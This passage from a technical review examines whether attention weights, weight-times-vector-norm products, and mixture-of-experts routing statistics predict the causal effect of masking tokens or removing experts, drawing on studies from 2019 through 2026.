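Deleting one word at a time and measuring the change in the prediction gave similarly weak correlations for the recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes this. The vector at one word's position can contain information from any other word, so a weight on that position doesn't apply to that word alone. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer.

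"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that gradients are not a ground truth for a word's importance, and that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower the correlation between gradients and attention weights. But gradients usually agreed much better with the effects of deleting words than either measure agreed with attention, which noise alone would not explain.

In the second test, they searched for attention rows that differed as much as possible from the original but changed the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They found very different rows for many texts. For one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste" in the original row and on "was" in the alternative, but the prediction was the same. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from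 them changed the prediction.

Arithmetic explains part of this result. A two-class prediction depends on a single number, so by Brunner and colleagues' count, the row of attention weights for a 179-word film review can change in at least 177 independent directions without affecting the prediction. However, the count guarantees this only for small changes, and Jain and Wallace found large ones.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, masked items in the final attention layer of text classifiers. Some of the classifiers used recurrent networks, some used convolutions that mix only neighbouring words, and some used neither. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near ties. But even when the two items' weights differed by 0.4, removing either one often had almost the same effect. In the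 recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the most-attended sentence changed the predicted class for only about 9% to 14% of documents.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, ranking by the gradient with respect to the weights needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights for more than half of the texts. Ranking by weight times gradient often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone. In the models that didn't mix information between words, ranking by weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

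The product works because it estimates how much the output would fall if the weight were zeroed. In the base run, the products are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.0, which match the drops in output when each weight was zeroed. The weights alone leave out how much each token contributes per unit of attention.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative rows. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for a new row separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one.

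Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions with equal weights on every word. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics and from 0.942 to 0.934 for the hockey and baseball posts. If a model can do without attention, changing its attention weights will have little effect. The hockey and baseball posts had also produced the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's first test, so part of that evidence comes from a poor test case.

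Next, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked fairly well. On film reviews, one model kept an F1 of 0.906 with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original attention, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But the trained models' attention could not be pushed as far from the original as the attention weights found by Jain and Wallace's search.

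Another test used the attention rows as fixed weights in a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. For anaemia, the last two sets of weights gave almost the same score, at 0.931 and 0.932. The original weights therefore usually contain information about which words are useful, but this doesn't show that those words caused the original model's prediction.

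Wiegreffe and Pinter trace much of the disagreement to the word "explanation". A *plausible* explanation gives people a sensible reason for a prediction, while a *faithful* one describes how the model arrived at it. They conclude that alternative rows don't undermine plausible explanations but should worry anyone looking for a single faithful one.

The objection that training might not have produced the substituted rows matters less for causal attribution than it did in that debate, because overwriting a row has a definite effect either way. Uniqueness also matters less, since two different rows can both be sufficient for the same prediction. Serrano and Smith's removal experiments address the causal question most directly. They suggest that attention is a noisy guide to causal effect, and that its quality depends on how much the model has already mixed information between words.

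*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to rank input words faithfully should use methods designed for that purpose, namely input saliency methods such as gradients. This is good advice for ranking words, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular attention head does.

### Multiplying by the length of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned to transformers and proposed a simple correction. They multiply each weight by the length of the vector it scales:

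importance of token j = aⱼ × ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The product is exactly how far the head's contribution to the residual stream moves if we set the weight to zero without renormalizing the other weights.

They applied this to BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token often gets a large weight, but its vectors tend to be short where its weight is large (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. This helps explain an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were not consistently smaller.

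Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match words between the two languages. For each English word the model had just read, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and choosing the one with the largest product gave 25.0%. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4%. When they instead used the English word the model was about to write, the error rates rose to 47.7% for the weight and 41.4% for the product.

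Agreement with human word alignments measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because the translation model might not use the words that people would match. Like zeroing, the product also has the weakness of treating a value of zero as "nothing". The earlier masking formula estimates the effect of masking better, and it too uses only numbers from the original run. Both formulas cover only the head's output and don't account for how later layers will respond.

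### Comparing attention with knockouts

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the 2019 dispute mostly concerned encoder models that classify text. More recent work compares attention with the effects of masking in transformers, including ones that generate text.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimize a single input vector until a frozen language model can reproduce a whole passage from it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector encoded about 1,440 tokens on average. But placing such a vector before the text it encodes makes the model worse at using that text. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, fell from 61.9% to 40.8%.

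The vector also attracts 20% to 60% of the attention in some intermediate layers. The obvious explanation is that it distracts the model from the real text. To test this, Tarasov and colleagues masked the vector in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layers where the vector is masked | Reproducing the passage | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | much worse | unchanged or slightly better |
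| One of the late layers with the most attention | about the same | about the same |
| The first several layers together | much worse | back to normal |
| Most of the layers, starting from the last | not the deciding comparison | still low |

The damage therefore happens in the early layers, and Tarasov and colleagues call the later attention a symptom. If they had masked only one late layer, the others might have compensated, but masking them together largely rules that out. They found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. However, a vector optimized in this way is unlike any ordinary token, so the mismatch between weight and effect may be more extreme than in normal text.

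Attention can be a good guide to which layers have a large effect but a poor guide to which heads do. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. Masking the attention from each option's marker token to its name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 lowered the rate to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%.

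Across layers, the amount of attention to the names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of masking that attention. Across heads, the correlation with the effect of removing a head was 0.01. But the head experiment replaced each head's whole output with its average, which removes everything the head does, not just its reading of names. Also, no single head had an effect above 8.8 percentage points, so there was little effect for attention to predict.

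*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across input positions, in a transformer that reads a sequence of numbers from number theory. The position for the prime 31 had the largest effect under patching but received less than 1% of the attention in the head shown. The position for 11, one of the two most attended, was not among the ten with the largest effects. The position for 31 may act through other heads, and one head's weights can't be used to check this.

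### Weights over earlier layers

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, examined a different kind of softmax weight. The residual stream normally gives all earlier outputs equal weight, but in the 0.6-billion-parameter model tested, each attention or feed-forward step takes a weighted average of them. Javadov masked one earlier output at a time, renormalized the other weights, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell on 200 retrieval questions.

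| Source | Weight in attention steps | Effect of masking | Weight in feed-forward steps | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vector | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Last completed block of layers | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Javadov describes this as a sharp dissociation between weight and importance, but in each kind of step, ranking the sources by weight and by effect gives the same order except that the top two are swapped. The weights are a much worse guide to the size of the effects. In the feed-forward steps, the original token vector has less than half the current block's weight but five times its effect. Nearly all of that effect occurs in the first third of the network, which an average over all layers hides.

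A second model in the same study shows why importance differs from mediation. Javadov took an ordinary transformer and imposed fixed weights that were the same for every text, with an average of 84% on the current block. Such weights can't mediate the effect of changing the text, yet masking the current block lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.24.

### An audit of expert statistics

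To save memory, engineers often delete, or prune, experts that seem unimportant. They usually judge importance from statistics collected while the model processes sample text. Engmann and colleagues tested whether four such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert:

- how often the router selects the expert
- the expert's activation norm, or the typical size of its output
- the expert's average gate weight when it runs
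- the standard deviation of its activations

They tested each statistic in five layers of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 60 tests in total. Each test used 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they used the statistic to rank the experts that the router had selected. They set the output of the top-ranked expert to zero and recorded the increase in loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Then they restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic is useful, removing the top-ranked expert should increase the loss more.

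Engmann and colleagues report Cohen's d, the average difference between the two removals divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It was below 0.23 in all 60 tests. Because 60 tests will produce some false positives, they required p < 0.0025 on a t-test and a consistent result on a Wilcoxon test, which depends less on extreme values. No statistic met both criteria. The closest was the standard deviation of activations in Qwen's last layer, with d = 0.222 and a t-test p-value of 0.002. They rejected this result as noise because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036.

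A control analysis ranked the experts by their gate weights for the token in question instead of by a statistic averaged over many tokens. The only positive result was in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.37, p = 0.0013). If the differences were normally distributed, an effect of this size would mean that the expert with the larger gate weight mattered more for about 59% of tokens. In Qwen and DeepSeek, d never exceeded 0.124.

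Engmann and colleagues use this control to argue that their tests could detect a real effect. But the control's Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, which is also above its corrected threshold of 0.01. If the Qwen result counts as noise by that standard, the OLMoE result should too. The two effects are almost the same size, so the contrast between averaged statistics and token-level weights is weaker than it looks.

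The signs of the effects also suggest that they are not pure noise. Engmann and colleagues call the effects inconsistent, but 44 of the 60 estimates are positive. For activation norm, 14 of 15 estimates are positive and the average d is about 0.07. For token-level gate weights, the average d is about 0.08. The tests may share tokens and are not independent, so this is only suggestive, but the pattern fits a weak effect better than no effect. The intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.07 in one test. Engmann and colleagues say only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect, not that the effects are zero.

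Gate weights did predict how far removing an expert moved the layer's output, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 across Qwen's 60 experts. This is partly true by construction, because that distance is the gate weight times the length of the expert's output. The distance correlated less strongly with the effect on the model's predictions, at between 0.08 and 0.39.

### Removing several experts

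Engmann and colleagues also removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE runs for a token, starting with the one that had the largest gate weight. They did this one layer at a time, at 500 token positions.

| Layer | Increase in loss, one removed | Two removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

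An increase of 0.083 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 8%, and an increase of 0.431 means that it falls by about 35%. Even in the last layer, the median increase was below 0.02. The average was high because a minority of tokens had much larger increases, above 2.6 for the worst 5%.

Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning works because the early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts to prune is harmless. They limit this claim to models that run a small fraction of their experts (6.7% to 12.5% in the models they tested) and leave open whether the statistics work better in models like Mixtral. They also note that their experiment removes one expert at one position, whereas pruning removes experts at every position and is often followed by retraining.

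### Why pruning by routing statistics can work

*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) reports that deleting experts at random from Qwen3-30B-A3B gave different results from choosing them by a statistic, which is evidence that the choice of experts matters. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks without retraining. The complete model scored 82.9%.

| How experts are chosen for deletion | 20% deleted | 40% deleted |
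|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.4% | 28.8% |
| Selected least often | 72.2% | 57.3% |
| Lowest gating scores | 73.4% | 59.3% |
| REAP | 81.9% | 74.2% |
| EASY-EP | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| SHAPE | 82.4% | 81.3% |

Choosing which experts to delete by simple routing statistics beats choosing them at random by more than 20 percentage points. So experts can be redundant within a layer at one token without being interchangeable when we delete many of them from every layer. Small losses can add up across layers and tokens.

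The audit and the pruning results are compatible because the audit compares only experts that run on the same token. Suppose that removing either of two experts raises the loss by 0.01 on tokens where it runs, but one runs on 20% of tokens and the other on 2%. The audit would show no difference between them, but deleting the first would raise the average loss ten times as much because the model uses it more often. Selection frequency can therefore be useful for deciding which experts to delete, even if it doesn't show which expert mattered for a given token.

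SHAPE, the method that Zhang proposes, scores experts by the combinations they appear in. It runs the model on 25 examples of the target task and counts how often the router selects each exact set of k experts. The score of expert i is the average, over all the sets that include it, of

(1/k) × (count of the set − αᵢ × N)

where N is the number of distinct sets that contain the other k − 1 experts. A large N suggests that those experts often work without expert i, which lowers its score. The factor αᵢ keeps the difference from becoming negative. In each layer, SHAPE then keeps the smallest group of experts that covers a chosen share of the total score.

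Zhang calls this a Shapley-style approximation. A true Shapley value would require measuring what happens when experts are missing, but SHAPE never removes an expert to compute its scores. It uses the number of times the router selects a set as the measure of that set's usefulness, so its scores are another routing statistic. If a set's other experts appear together in no other set, N is 1, and the score mostly reflects how often the router selects that combination.

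The evidence that SHAPE improves on other advanced methods is weak. With 20% of experts deleted, it ties with EASY-EP, which uses information from the task. With 40% deleted, it leads by 2.3 points, but by only 0.2 points when GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is excluded. On GPQA-Diamond, SHAPE's pruned model scored 67.7%, well above the full model's 58.6%, and Zhang gives no intervals to show how much of this difference could be chance. The gap between random deletion and all the other methods is much larger and harder to dismiss.

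### When a weight is a useful screening signal

A small attention weight is more informative about a token's effect than a large one. By the masking formula, removing a token with a weight of 0.01 moves the head's output by only about 1% of the distance between that output and the token's value vector. Unless that vector is extreme, the token can't have much effect through that head at that position. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because removing the token changes little if the remaining tokens have similar value vectors. However, a small weight in one head doesn't limit the token's effect through other heads, and many small weights can add up.

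Weights are most useful for drawing up a shortlist within one head or one expert layer. Multiplying them by the vectors they scale, or using the masking formula, takes little compute and is better founded than using the weights alone. For attributing a prediction to input words, raw weights are safest when the model has not yet mixed information between words, as in the simple classifiers of 2019. In a deep transformer, the choice of layer needs a separate test, because the crammed vector received the most attention in the layers where masking it had the least effect.

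How often the router selects an expert on text from the intended task is a reasonable first guide to whether the model can do without it. For explaining a single prediction, an expert's gate weight indicates roughly how far the layer's output would move if the expert were removed, but the evidence that it predicts the change in the model's answer is weak. In either case, the check should include both high-ranked and randomly chosen low-ranked experts, because testing only the high-ranked ones can't reveal important experts that were ranked low.
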